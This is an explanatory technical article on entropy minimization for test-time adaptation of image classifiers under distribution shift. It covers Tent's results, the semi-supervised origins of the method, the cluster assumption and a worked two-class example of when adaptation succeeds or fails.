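# Why minimizing prediction entropy can correct errors under distribution shift

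## What is entropy minimization, and why is it surprising that it fixes errors?

Entropy minimization is a technique for improving a trained classifier, a model that sorts inputs such as photographs into a fixed set of classes, using unlabeled data. It adjusts the model's parameters to make its predictions on the new data more confident. Researchers mostly apply it when the new inputs differ from the training data, for instance foggy street scenes after training on clear ones. The classifier then often makes fewer mistakes, even though the procedure uses no information about which predictions were wrong.

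### Logits, probabilities and entropy

A modern image classifier is a neural network, often with millions of parameters, that computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one, giving class i the probability p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j), where z_i is its logit. For example, if a classifier with the classes cat, dog and fox computes the logits 2, 1 and 0 for a photograph, softmax gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The classifier predicts the class with the highest probability, which here is cat.

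Training uses labeled examples and, for classifiers, usually the cross-entropy loss, which for one example is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct class. If the photograph shows a cat, the loss is −log 0.665, or 0.41 with natural logarithms. If it shows a dog, the loss is 1.41. Gradient descent changes the parameters a little at a time in the direction that lowers the average loss over the training examples.

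Prediction entropy is a number that anyone can compute without knowing what the photograph shows:

H(p) = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

Entropy is the average of the three possible cross-entropy losses, each weighted by the model's own probability for the corresponding class. For the photograph above, this is 0.665 × 0.41 + 0.245 × 1.41 + 0.090 × 2.41, or about 0.83. Here is the same calculation for a completely undecided prediction and a more confident one.

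| Logits (cat, dog, fox) | Probabilities | Entropy | Loss if it is a cat | Loss if it is a dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.333, 0.333, 0.333 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2, 1, 0 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 1.41 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 2.14 |

Entropy is highest when all classes are equally probable (log 3 for three classes, log 1,000 or about 6.9 for a thousand) and zero when one class has probability 1. Doubling the logits from 2, 1, 0 to 4, 2, 0 keeps the ranking of the classes the same but cuts the entropy nearly in half.

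### Distribution shift and test-time adaptation

A classifier can be accurate on data like its training data and much less accurate on other data. The training data are called the source data, the data it is used on are the target data, and a difference between the two distributions is a distribution shift. *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra et al., 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose model was trained on clear daylight scenes and then has to handle snow, fog and glare. The classes and the correct label for any given image stay the same, but the images look different. Statisticians call this covariate shift, and most work on entropy minimization at test time concerns it.

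Engineers can prepare for a shift during training by collecting data from many environments or by training on labeled source data and unlabeled target data together. These approaches require some idea of what shift to expect, or access to both datasets at once. Test-time adaptation requires neither. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, He and Tan, 2023) defines it as adapting an already trained model to unlabeled target data before making predictions. The method doesn't use the source data, which matters when that data consists of medical records or is too large to ship with the model.

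Without labels, we cannot compute the cross-entropy loss, so we have to minimize another quantity, usually the entropy of the model's predictions.

### Tent, the standard procedure

*Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020), short for test entropy, turned this choice into a simple algorithm. Entropy had been an extra term in training since Yves Grandvalet and Yoshua Bengio's 2004 work on partly labeled data. Tent made it the only objective and applied it after training.

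The algorithm modifies the network's normalization layers. In the networks that Wang and colleagues used, these layers appear throughout the model and process each channel (the output of one learned feature detector) separately. A layer subtracts a mean μ from the channel's values, divides by a standard deviation σ, multiplies by a scale γ, and adds a shift β. The network learned γ and β in training, whereas μ and σ are statistics of the source data.

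Tent discards the stored μ and σ. For each batch of target inputs (64 images in the ImageNet experiments), it computes a new mean and standard deviation from the batch at every normalization layer during the forward pass, then returns the top classes as its answers. Next, it calculates the average entropy of the batch's predictions and takes one small gradient step on γ and β to lower it. These make up less than 1% of the network's parameters, and the rest stay fixed. Because Tent has already returned its answers for the current batch, the update first affects the next one. Tent repeats this process for as long as data arrive.

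The restriction to scales and shifts was important. When Wang and colleagues updated all the parameters, the model never did better than with no adaptation. Updating only the last layer could improve accuracy at first, but accuracy fell with further steps.

### How much it gains

The main test in 2020 was ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur, snow and JPEG compression, to photographs from ImageNet's 1,000 classes, at five severities each. Re-estimating the normalization statistics, without any gradient step, gave an error rate of 49.9%. Adding the entropy steps lowered it to 44.0%. The best competing result from special training methods was 47.4%, so Tent set a record for the benchmark without changing how the model was trained.

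Tent both updates the normalization statistics and minimizes entropy, and the new statistics account for a large part of the total gain. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C are smaller benchmarks of the same type, with 10 and 100 classes. At the highest severity, the unadapted model was wrong on 40.8% of CIFAR-10-C images. The new statistics alone cut this to 17.3%, and the entropy steps cut it further to 14.3%. On CIFAR-100-C, the error rate fell from 67.2% to 42.6% and then to 37.3%.

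In *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) replicated this split by running both versions on all 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C. Re-estimated statistics raised accuracy by 12.17 points on average and full Tent by 13.29. Their confidence intervals overlap widely, so this experiment alone does not establish that the entropy step helps. Both versions lowered accuracy in six or seven of the 75 conditions. These were mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast and focus, where the original model was already about 90% accurate or better.

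Networks with no batch statistics to re-estimate give cleaner evidence for the entropy step. One is the vision transformer ViT-B/16, which normalizes each input separately. In *Decoupled Entropy Minimization*, Ma, Li and Xiang (2025) measured its accuracy over 15 corrupted versions of ImageNet at 38.8% without adaptation and 53.1% with Tent. This gain of more than 14 points has to come from the gradient steps.

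Adaptation also helps on images the model did not adapt on. Wang and colleagues adapted a model on one set of corrupted CIFAR-100 images and tested it on another. When the two sets were the same size, the error rate was within 0.1 points of what they got by adapting on the test images themselves. So the adaptation steps change something general about how the network handles the corruption. But Tent did not help on ImageNetV2, a new set of photographs collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure, and it made a model trained on handwritten digits worse at reading house numbers.

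Tent is no longer the best method available, but its objective, entropy minimization, is still widely used. In *The Batch Size Can Be One*, Hwang, Oh and colleagues (2026) found that when images arrive one at a time, Tent averaged 24.1% accuracy on ImageNet-C with a ResNet-50 network, while their own method, which doesn't use the entropy loss, averaged 49.6%. They still describe entropy minimization as the most common way to adapt a model at test time, and Nielen, Ambekar and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse*, call it the dominant objective in the field.

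### Why anyone expected it to work

Wang and colleagues chose entropy because, on CIFAR-100-C, predictions with lower entropy were wrong less often, and average entropy and average cross-entropy loss rose together as the corruption grew more severe. The rank correlation between the two was 0.61, according to *tent*, the slides for their conference talk (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2021).

Later studies found much the same on different data. *The Entropy Enigma* (Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2024) reports that, on ImageNet photographs with moderate noise, average entropy was 1.85 for the images the model classified correctly and 2.84 for the whole set. *Adaptive Cascading Network for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) reports that entropy and error both rise with corruption severity on CIFAR-10-C, and both fall as a model adapts to more of the target data.

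These correlations make entropy a usable but rough indicator of how badly a model is doing on unlabeled data. The 2021 evidence that lowering entropy also reduces errors is much weaker. Across the same 75 conditions of CIFAR-100-C, the change in entropy that Tent produced had a rank correlation of only 0.22 with the change in loss. Both usually fell, but in some conditions entropy fell while the loss rose.

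### The puzzle

In October 2022, a user of the Tent code asked on the project's GitHub Issues page, "how does minimizing the shannon entropy increase the accuracy of classification?"

It is surprising that minimizing entropy fixes errors because entropy is computed only from the model's probabilities, without the true label. For the earlier photograph with logits 2, 1 and 0, moving to 4, 2 and 0 lowers the entropy from 0.83 to 0.44 whatever the photograph shows. If it shows a cat, the true loss falls from 0.41 to 0.14, but if it shows a dog, the model's wrong prediction becomes more confident and the true loss rises from 1.41 to 2.14. *ZeroSiam* (2025) describes this problem, noting that minimizing entropy drives up the largest logit whether or not it belongs to the true class.

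The answer does not change in this example either. If gradient descent could move the three logits of a single prediction freely, each step would raise the leading logit by more than any other, so the leading class would stay ahead until it held all the probability. To avoid this trivial solution, Wang and colleagues optimized a whole batch of predictions at once through the same γ and β, so the algorithm cannot simply sharpen each answer separately. That does not yet explain why a change shared by the whole batch should favor the right answers over the wrong ones.

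The usual justifications for entropy minimization do little to explain how it corrects errors. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that the method assumes confident predictions on the target data are usually correct. This is a reason to trust the confident predictions, but it hardly explains how the others improve. *WISE-ATTA* (2026) motivates the method by saying that many shifts mainly lower a model's confidence without changing its predicted class. Read literally, that would predict no gain in accuracy, since a shift that never changes the predicted class causes no new errors to correct.

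Models with similarly low entropy can also differ widely in accuracy. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) compares runs of *DeYO*, a later method that builds on Tent by selecting and reweighting the inputs it learns from. The runs differed only in their random seed and adapted to heavily blurred images that arrived one at a time. Two of them ended with nearly identical entropy, 0.247 and 0.241, but the first classified 45.1% of the images correctly and the second 34.6%.

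Entropy minimization can improve accuracy even when the model adapts only to images it initially got wrong, so building on answers that were already right can't fully explain why it works. Press and colleagues removed every image that the model had initially classified correctly and ran Tent on the rest. Accuracy on a separate set of images still rose by 10.5 points, compared with 12.4 points when they left the correct ones in.

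## Where did the idea come from, and what does it assume about the data?

Entropy minimization began as a training method for semi-supervised learning, where a training set contains a few labeled inputs and many unlabeled ones from the same distribution. It was not designed with distribution shift in mind. Semi-supervised problems are common because inputs are often easy to collect, while labels need an expert. For example, a hospital may have a million scans but a radiologist's diagnosis for only two thousand of them, and want to use all the scans to train a better classifier than it could with the labeled ones alone.

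Chapelle, Schölkopf and Zien (2006), in *Semi-Supervised Learning*, trace the oldest method of using unlabeled data in classification, now called self-training, to papers from 1965 to 1970. The classifier trains on the labeled inputs, assigns labels to some of the unlabeled ones, and trains again with its own labels added. Chapelle and colleagues found this unsatisfactory because the effect depends on the learning algorithm it uses. If that algorithm only minimizes the number of training errors, the extra labels change nothing, since the classifier makes no errors on labels it assigned itself. Other algorithms do move the decision boundary, but it was often unclear what self-training with them assumed about the data.

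### Why unlabeled inputs drop out of the likelihood

In *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* (2004), Grandvalet and Bengio first asked what one has to assume for unlabeled data to be useful, and then derived a training objective from the answer.

Unlabeled data is obviously useful for training a generative classifier, which models how the inputs of each class are distributed, for example as one bell-shaped cloud per class. Every additional input helps locate the clouds. A discriminative classifier, such as logistic regression or the neural networks that people adapt at test time, models only the probability of each class given the input, not how the inputs are distributed.

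Unlabeled inputs have no effect on maximum likelihood training of a discriminative classifier. A labeled input x of class y contributes log p_y(x) to the log-likelihood. For an unlabeled input, we know only that its class is one of the K possible classes, and the model gives that event the probability p_1(x) + … + p_K(x). This sum is 1 for every setting of the parameters, so the input contributes log 1 = 0. If the photograph from the previous section were unlabeled, the likelihood would be the same for logits of 2, 1 and 0 as for 4, 2 and 0.

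The argument requires labels to be missing at random, meaning that whether a label is missing does not depend on the class. Opinion polls can violate this, since people who refuse to answer may lean toward the answer they find embarrassing. Even when labels are missing at random, a Bayesian prior does not by itself make unlabeled data useful. Grandvalet and Bengio cite a remark by the statistician Matthias Seeger that unlabeled data are useless if the prior treats the distribution of inputs and the rule for labeling them as independent, so the prior has to assume a connection between the two.

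### The entropy prior

Grandvalet and Bengio chose that connection by looking at cases where statisticians had already proved that unlabeled data help. Studies of mixtures of two classes, by O'Neill in 1978 and by Castelli and Cover in 1996, had found that an unlabeled input carries less information the more the classes overlap. So anyone who expects to benefit from unlabeled data is already assuming that the classes overlap little, and that assumption can be built into the prior.

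They measured overlap by the conditional entropy H(Y|X), the average uncertainty about the class once the input is known, which is zero if the classes do not overlap. Requiring this quantity to be small on average does not pin down a prior, so they took the least committal distribution that satisfies the requirement:

P(θ) ∝ exp(−λ H(Y|X))

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, and the positive number λ is larger the less overlap we expect. Computing H(Y|X) exactly would take a model of how inputs are distributed, which a discriminative classifier lacks. Grandvalet and Bengio replaced it with an average over the inputs at hand, and this average is the prediction entropy from the previous section. Adding the log of the prior to the log-likelihood gives their criterion, which training maximizes:

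C(θ) = Σ_labeled log p_{y_i}(x_i) − λ Σ_unlabeled H(p(x_i))

The first sum is ordinary supervised training with the cross-entropy loss. The second subtracts the prediction entropy of each unlabeled input, weighted by λ. Setting λ to zero leaves only supervised learning.

In an earlier working paper, *Learning from Partial Labels with Minimum Entropy*, Grandvalet and Bengio (2004) rewrote the entropy term as a distance from the uniform distribution, which shows that maximizing C pushes every unlabeled prediction away from an even split. They warned that this makes the probabilities over-confident. The criterion helps to choose a class, but its probabilities are biased estimates of how likely that class is.

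The other side effect occurs with flexible models. A model that can change abruptly between any two data points can be certain at all of them wherever its boundary lies, so the average entropy over the sample does not measure class overlap. Grandvalet and Bengio therefore added weight decay, a smoothness penalty that keeps the parameters small.

### The cluster assumption and low-density separation

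The assumption that classes overlap little has a geometric counterpart in the cluster assumption. As Chapelle and colleagues state it, points in the same cluster are likely to share a class. This allows a class to consist of several clusters and only excludes clusters that contain a substantial mixture of classes.

Low-density separation requires the decision boundary to lie in a region with few inputs. Chapelle and colleagues treat this as equivalent to the cluster assumption, which follows if a cluster is a set of points connected through densely populated regions. A boundary through a dense region cuts a cluster and gives its two parts different classes, which violates the cluster assumption. Conversely, if one cluster contains large groups from two classes, any boundary between the groups has to cross a dense region of the cluster.

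In their example of handwritten digits, an image exactly on the boundary between 0 and 1 would probably look like a very elongated zero, which few people write.

*Generalization Error Bounds in Semi-supervised Classification Under the Cluster Assumption* (Rigollet, 2007) gave the assumption a probabilistic form. It considers only the region where the density of inputs is at least some threshold t. This region splits into connected pieces, with technical conditions that remove thin bridges and merge pieces lying very close together. The assumption is that the more probable class is the same everywhere within a piece. Individual labels can still be noisy. For example, a piece where 70% of the inputs are cats and 30% are dogs satisfies the assumption as long as cats are in the majority throughout. Lowering t makes the pieces larger and the assumption stronger, so choosing a lower t means trusting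 the assumption more.

The entropy term favors low-density separation because entropy is highest at the boundary. With two classes, let m be the gap between the two logits, so the predicted class has probability 1/(1 + e^−m). The entropy is 0.69 on the boundary (m = 0), 0.37 at m = 2 and 0.04 at m = 5. If m grows at a fixed rate with distance from the boundary, the total entropy is low when few inputs lie near the boundary. Doubling the logits also lowers the entropy without moving the boundary, but weight decay penalizes this.

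### Self-training and support vector machines as limiting cases

When λ = 1, each unlabeled input adds Σ_c p_c log p_c to the criterion. This is the log-likelihood it would add if it were labeled with the model's own predicted probabilities, and it has the same weight as the log-likelihood of a human-labeled input. Grandvalet and Bengio equate this case with self-training.

"Entropy Regularization", a chapter in the book *Semi-Supervised Learning* edited by Chapelle and colleagues, connects entropy minimization to self-training through an algorithm that alternates between labeling the unlabeled inputs and refitting the model to those labels. The algorithm computes the labels by raising each predicted probability to the power 1/(1 − λ), where λ is the weight on the entropy penalty, and rescaling the results to sum to one. At λ = 0.5 this squares the probabilities, which is equivalent to doubling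 the logits. As λ approaches 1, all the probability moves to the top class, giving hard labels as in self-training.

The two methods are closely related, but their losses differ. For the photograph with logits 2, 1 and 0, a hard label for "cat" gives a loss of 0.41, while the entropy is 0.83. Both losses reach zero only when the model is certain.

An intermediate λ lets the unlabeled inputs count for less than the labeled ones. The entropy term gives the criterion many local optima, and raising λ slowly from zero makes training less likely to stop in a poor one.

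In a limiting case, the criterion also leads to a support vector machine, a classifier that chooses the boundary with the widest margin, meaning the largest distance to the nearest training input. The statistician Vladimir Vapnik had proposed counting unlabeled inputs in the margin as well, which gives the transductive support vector machine. Grandvalet and Bengio proved that, for a linear classifier with two classes and separable labeled data, the maximizer of C approaches this widest-margin boundary as the bound on the size of the weights goes to infinity.

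The proof depends on how fast the losses fall as the logit gap m grows. For large m, a labeled input on the correct side of the boundary has a loss of about e^−m, and an unlabeled input about λm e^−m. Scaling up the weights multiplies every gap by the same factor. If two unlabeled inputs have reached gaps of 10 and 20, the one nearer the boundary has more than ten thousand times the entropy of the other. The total loss therefore depends almost entirely on the inputs closest to the boundary, and the best way to reduce it is to increase the smallest distance. The theorem describes the global optimum, which an algorithm may fail to find.

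### What the 2004 experiments found

Grandvalet and Bengio tested the criterion on artificial data with controlled overlap. The two classes were Gaussian clouds in 50 dimensions, with means at (a, …, a) and (−a, …, −a). By varying a, they set the Bayes error, the error of the best possible classifier, to values from 1% to 20%. They combined these error rates with 50, 100 or 200 labeled examples and between 1 and 100 times as many unlabeled ones, and drew ten training samples for each of the 75 resulting settings. They chose λ by tenfold cross-validation, repeatedly holding out a tenth of the labeled data, measuring the error on it, and keeping the value that worked best.

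Averaged over all settings, logistic regression on the labeled data alone had an error of 14.9%. Adding the entropy term reduced it to 14.1%. With every label known, the error would have been 10.4%, so the entropy term closed less than a fifth of the gap. The gain was largest where the classes overlapped little, as the theory predicted.

The rival method, a generative model using a mixture of two Gaussians, had an average error of 15.6%. It had exactly the right form for the data and started from the true parameters, but it had many more parameters to estimate. It outperformed the entropy method only when there was 100 times as much unlabeled data as labeled data.

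Grandvalet and Bengio then made the generative mixture model slightly wrong by drawing 2% of the examples from a much wider distribution. The mixture model now did worse than plain logistic regression at every sample size, and beyond a certain point more unlabeled data increased its error, while the entropy method kept improving.

The most informative test deliberately violated the cluster assumption. The inputs still formed two clouds, but the class depended only on whether the second coordinate exceeded the first, so the correct boundary ran through the middle of both clouds. The mixture model's error rose steadily as unlabeled data accumulated. For the entropy method, the labeled data contradicted the assumption, so cross-validation chose a λ close to zero, which effectively turned off the entropy term. The method therefore performed almost exactly as well as training on labeled data alone.

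They also compared the method with a manifold-learning technique, the consistency method, which spreads labels between nearby points on the assumption that the data lie close to a low-dimensional surface. With 50 labeled examples, the test errors were:

| Data | Method | 50 unlabeled | 1,500 unlabeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Gaussian clouds | Entropy | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| | Consistency | 21.4% | 26.8% |
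| Clouds with outliers | Entropy | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| | Consistency | 22.0% | 27.7% |
| Boundary through the clouds | Entropy | 8.7% | 7.2% |
| | Consistency | 51.6% | 50.2% |

Grandvalet and Bengio concede that this comparison is unfair to the consistency method, because the data fill 50 dimensions and do not lie on a low-dimensional surface.

The 2004 paper's only test on real images gave much weaker results. It used 375 photographs of faces showing seven expressions, with a tenth of them labeled. The entropy term lowered the error from 53.6% to 52.0%, a difference within the reported uncertainty. People get about 20% of the same photographs wrong. The paper's evidence for entropy minimization therefore comes mostly from data drawn from Gaussian distributions, in a setting where labeled data can be used to reduce the weight on the entropy term.

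### How much can unlabeled data add?

Other algorithms also used low-density separation. *Semi-Supervised Classification by Low Density Separation* (Chapelle and Zien, 2005) applied it to support vector machines, using unlabeled data to define distances between inputs and penalizing decision boundaries that cross a cluster. The theoretical question was how many fewer labels such methods would need.

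Rigollet proved that the saving can be very large inside clusters and that there is none outside them. Suppose that we know the clusters exactly and give each one the majority label of the n labeled inputs, counting only those that fall inside it. For each cluster, define a number r_j by multiplying the cluster's share of all inputs by the lead of its majority class. A cluster that holds half the inputs and is 90% cats and 10% dogs has r_j = 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.4. The expected error within clusters, beyond that of the best possible classifier, is then at most

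2 Σ_j r_j exp(−n r_j² / 2)

With two such clusters, the bound is about 3% for 50 labels and 0.05% for 100. Supervised learning typically improves much more slowly, in proportion to 1/√n or at best about 1/n. When the clusters are unknown, estimating them from m unlabeled inputs adds an error that shrinks as a power of m, so it matters little when unlabeled data are plentiful. Labels are still needed to tell whether a cluster contains cats or dogs, because unlabeled data can only outline the clusters.

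Ben-David, Lu and Pál (2008), in *Does Unlabeled Data Provably Help?*, studied semi-supervised learning without any assumption linking labels to clusters. They gave the learner perfect knowledge of the input distribution, which is more than any finite sample provides. In their simplest case, inputs are numbers on a line, with one class below an unknown threshold and the other above it. A supervised learner needs about ln(1/δ)/ε labeled examples to get the error below ε with probability 1 − δ. The semi-supervised learner needs roughly half as many if it places its threshold so that half of the probability between the closest labeled examples of the two classes lies on each side. Ben-David and colleagues proved that no method can save substantially more in the worst case.

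Their proof uses the fact that stretching the line can turn any smooth distribution into a uniform one, while thresholds remain thresholds. Learning the threshold is then no easier when the data form two clear clusters than when they have no structure, because the true threshold could be anywhere, including the middle of a cluster.

They conjectured that similar limits hold much more widely. Darnstädt, Simon and Szörényi later presented a contrary result in *Unlabeled Data Does Provably Help* (2013), so the factor of two should not be taken as a general law of learning.

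Ben-David and colleagues also showed that low-density separation can fail even when the data look ideal for it, with each class forming its own single cluster. If the classes are bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and means at 0 and 2, the best threshold is at 1, where the combined density is highest. If the means are 0 and 4 and the second curve is twice as wide as the first, the combined density dips between them, but a threshold at the lowest point of the dip makes about a quarter more mistakes than the best one. In an extreme case with triangular densities, the lowest-density threshold makes twice as many mistakes as the best one. In all these cases, the point of lowest density differs from the best boundary because the classes overlap.

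These results seem to contradict Rigollet's, but Singh, Nowak and Zhu (2008), in *Unlabeled data*, explained much of the disagreement by considering how many labels are available. Their theory uses a margin γ, the smallest width of a region with a single label or the smallest gap between clusters. For any fixed γ, enough labeled data will reveal the regions and make unlabeled data superfluous. With a fixed number of labels, however, γ can be so small that supervised learning fails even though knowing the clusters would give a small error. Theories that let the number of labels grow without limit don't capture this benefit of unlabeled data.

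A method can also estimate how strongly to rely on the assumption. *Density-sensitive semisupervised inference* (2012) makes the strength of its assumption a parameter, which has much the same role as λ, and shows that a method can adapt to the right value. It also gives conditions under which a semi-supervised method has a lower predictive risk than any supervised one.

### What disappears at test time

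Test-time adaptation drops the sum over labeled examples from Grandvalet and Bengio's criterion and keeps the entropy term. In Bayesian terms, this leaves a prior with no likelihood. The prior is highest for any model that is certain about every input, whether or not its predictions are correct.

In the support vector limit, labeled points from both classes force the boundary to pass between them, and the widest margin is a sensible place to put it. Without labeled points, the boundary can move outside the whole dataset, as far from every input as we like. All the inputs then belong to one class, and the entropy of their predictions is nearly zero.

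The source labels still affect adaptation indirectly, because it starts from parameters trained on them. Those parameters already assign a class to each cluster, as the majority vote does in Rigollet's procedure. Swapping the classes of two clusters leaves the entropy unchanged, so if a shift has moved most of a cluster across the source boundary, minimizing entropy can assign the rest to the wrong class too. Whether the initial assignments are still good enough depends on the shift.

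There is also no way to choose λ when adapting a deployed model. In the experiment where the boundary ran through both clouds, cross-validation on labeled data protected the classifier from a false assumption, but someone adapting a deployed model has no labeled target data for that check. They can only limit how far the model moves, for instance by taking small steps and updating few parameters, as Tent does.

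## How can a step toward more confidence turn a wrong answer into a right one?

A step toward more confidence cannot correct a wrong answer for an input considered alone, because lowering the entropy of one prediction always strengthens the class that already has the highest probability. A wrong answer can change only because all inputs share the same parameters. A step that makes other predictions more confident also moves this one, sometimes across the decision boundary. Whether it moves in the right direction depends on where the other inputs lie.

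### The gradient of entropy

Gradient descent changes each logit in the direction that lowers H, so we need the derivative of H with respect to a logit z_i. Raising z_i changes the probability of every class j by p_j (1[i = j] − p_i), where 1[i = j] is 1 if i and j are the same class and 0 otherwise. Therefore

∂H/∂z_i = −Σ_j (log p_j + 1) p_j (1[i = j] − p_i)

= −p_i (log p_i + 1) + p_i Σ_j p_j (log p_j + 1)

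= −p_i (log p_i + H)

The last step uses Σ_j p_j log p_j = −H. *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the same derivation and notes that this gradient acts on all classes, so it sharpens the whole prediction and not just the relative probabilities of the top few classes.

Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so it changes logit i in proportion to p_i (log p_i + H). H is the average of the possible cross-entropy losses −log p_i, weighted by the predicted probabilities, so a logit rises when its class has a below-average loss and falls when the loss is above average. For the photograph with logits 2, 1 and 0, the values of this expression are +0.283 for cat, −0.141 for dog and −0.142 for fox.

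The pull also equals p_i (z_i − z̄), where z̄ is the average logit weighted by the predicted probabilities, so descent pushes every logit away from that average. This equals Σ_j p_i p_j (z_i − z_j), so descent also pushes each pair of classes apart, but only if both have some probability.

Several logits can rise at once. With probabilities of 0.45, 0.44 and 0.11, the pulls are +0.074, +0.063 and −0.137. Kang and Guo (2026) proved in *CAMA* that the leading class always has the largest pull. Its pull is never negative, and a rival's pull is either zero or less, or the product of two positive factors that are both smaller than the leader's. A descent step on the logits therefore widens the leader's gap over every class below it. *Adaptive Debiasing Tsallis Entropy for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) credits Farina and colleagues with showing in 2024 that entropy minimization does not change the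 dominant class.

When a photograph contains several objects, sharpening the prediction toward "cat" can suppress a dog that is also there. *Multi-Label Test-Time Adaptation with Bound Entropy Minimization* (2025) avoids this by adding constants to the k highest logits, so that they all equal the top one, before computing the entropy. Gradient descent then raises all k logits.

### Two classes

With two classes, only the gap between the logits matters. Call it z, so that p = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the probability of the first class, and the boundary is at z = 0. The derivative becomes

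dH/dz = −z p (1 − p)

and the pull is z p (1 − p). It has the same sign as z, so it always points away from the boundary.

| z | Probability of the leading class | Pull |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.118 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.197 |
| 1.54 | 82% | 0.224 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.136 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.033 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.003 |

The gradient of entropy with respect to the logit is zero for an input exactly on the decision boundary, because neither class is ahead. It is largest near 82% confidence and almost zero for very confident inputs.

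Ma and colleagues consider this fading a defect, which they call reward collapse, because the most confident predictions are usually the most reliable ones. To study it, they split the entropy into two parts:

H = −Σ_i p_i z_i + log Σ_i e^{z_i}

The first part produces a pull of p_i (1 + z_i − z̄) on each logit and the second a pull of −p_i, which lowers the logits of more probable classes the most. When the model adapted to one ImageNet-C corruption at a time, dropping the second part raised accuracy from 40.0% to 41.7% with a ResNet-50 but lowered it from 53.1% to 48.6% with the vision transformer ViT-B/16. One possible reason is that a model can reduce the first part without becoming more confident, because adding 1 to every logit lowers this part by 1 without changing any probability.

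Ma and colleagues got more consistent results when they kept both parts but rescaled each input's loss to give confident inputs more weight. This added 3.7 points with the ResNet-50 and 0.9 with the transformer. So the fading seems to reduce accuracy somewhat on this benchmark, but it is also useful, as the example below shows.

### How one input moves another

Suppose that we take a small gradient step on the total entropy of a batch, with learning rate η. By the chain rule, the logit gap of input i changes by approximately

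Δz_i = η Σ_j K_ij g_j

where g_j is the pull of input j, and K_ij measures how similarly the parameters affect inputs i and j. (It is the inner product of the gradients of z_i and z_j with respect to the parameters.) The term for j = i always pushes the input further in its current direction. The prediction can change only if the other terms point the other way and outweigh it.

If every input had its own private parameters, K_ij would be zero for different inputs, and every prediction would become more confident but keep the same label. If two inputs respond to the parameters in nearly the same way, their predictions move nearly together. According to Nielen and colleagues, nearby inputs to a network receive similar gradients, so entropy minimization refines groups of similarly predicted inputs instead of correcting each one independently.

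The pull function also determines which mistakes are easy to correct. An input just on the wrong side of the boundary has almost no pull of its own, so the rest of the batch can move it easily. An input at z = 5 that should be negative also has a weak pull at first, 0.033. As the others push it back toward the boundary, its opposing pull grows to 0.224 at z = 1.54, then fades to zero at the boundary. After it crosses, its own pull helps move it further in the right direction.

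A loss can also link predictions directly. *What Entropy-Based View Selection Cannot See* (2026) analyzes methods that average the predictions for several views of one image, such as different crops, and minimize the entropy of the average. The average then determines which of two classes a view's logits move toward, so a view that favors dog can move toward cat if the average favors cat, even without shared parameters. A view that gives one class all the probability contributes zero gradient. Ordinary entropy minimization uses a separate entropy for each input, so the link has to come from shared parameters.

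### A worked example with two outcomes

Suppose each input is a single number x, and a classifier computes z = 4(x + b), predicting class B if z is positive and class A if z is negative. In the source data, class A lies at −1.5, −1.0 and −0.5, and class B at 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. With b = 0, the boundary is at x = 0, midway between the classes, and all six predictions are right.

Now a distribution shift adds the same amount to every input. Only b can adapt, much like the shift parameter β in a normalization layer. The boundary is at x = −b, so lowering b moves the boundary to the right.

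A shift of 0.6 puts one member of class A, at x = 0.1, on the wrong side. A shift of 1.2 puts two there. These are the starting logits and pulls, with b = 0:

| Class | x after shift of 0.6 | z | Pull | x after shift of 1.2 | z | Pull |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.9 | −3.6 | −0.093 | −0.3 | −1.2 | −0.213 |
| A | −0.4 | −1.6 | −0.224 | 0.2 | 0.8 | +0.171 |
| A | 0.1 | 0.4 | +0.096 | 0.7 | 2.8 | +0.151 |
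| B | 1.1 | 4.4 | +0.053 | 1.7 | 6.8 | +0.008 |
| B | 1.6 | 6.4 | +0.011 | 2.2 | 8.8 | +0.001 |
| B | 2.1 | 8.4 | +0.002 | 2.7 | 10.8 | +0.000 |
| Sum | | | −0.16 | | | +0.12 |

Changing b affects all six inputs in the same way, so only the sum of their pulls matters. After the smaller shift, the sum is negative. The misclassified point at 0.1 pulls toward class B, but its neighbor at −0.4 is near the confidence where the pull is strongest and outweighs it. Descent therefore lowers b and moves the boundary right. With a learning rate of 0.1 on the total entropy, b is −0.062 after one step and −0.134 after two. By then the boundary has passed 0.1, so the point there is classified correctly and pulls toward its correct class. The boundary stops at 0.6, in the middle of the gap between the classes, where the pulls cancel.

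After the larger shift, two members of class A are on the wrong side, and their combined pull is greater than that of the one still classified correctly. Descent raises b, so the boundary moves left, away from the gap at 1.2. By the fifth step, it has passed the last correctly classified member of class A. Every pull is now positive, so b keeps rising, ever more slowly.

| | Shift of 0.6 | Shift of 1.2 |
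|---|---|---|
| Errors before adaptation | 1 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Boundary | moves from 0 to 0.6 | moves left past all the data |
| Total entropy | falls from 1.33 to 0.95 | falls from 1.39 toward 0 |
| Errors after adaptation | 0 of 6 | 3 of 6 |

With the same loss, learning rate and data layout, adaptation succeeds after the smaller shift and fails after the larger one, and the failed adaptation reaches the lower entropy. For these six points, adaptation starts to fail at a shift of about 0.96, just before the middle member of class A reaches the boundary. Entropy could also reach zero after the smaller shift if the boundary moved far outside the data, but small steps from the source boundary move it into the gap between the classes, where it stops.

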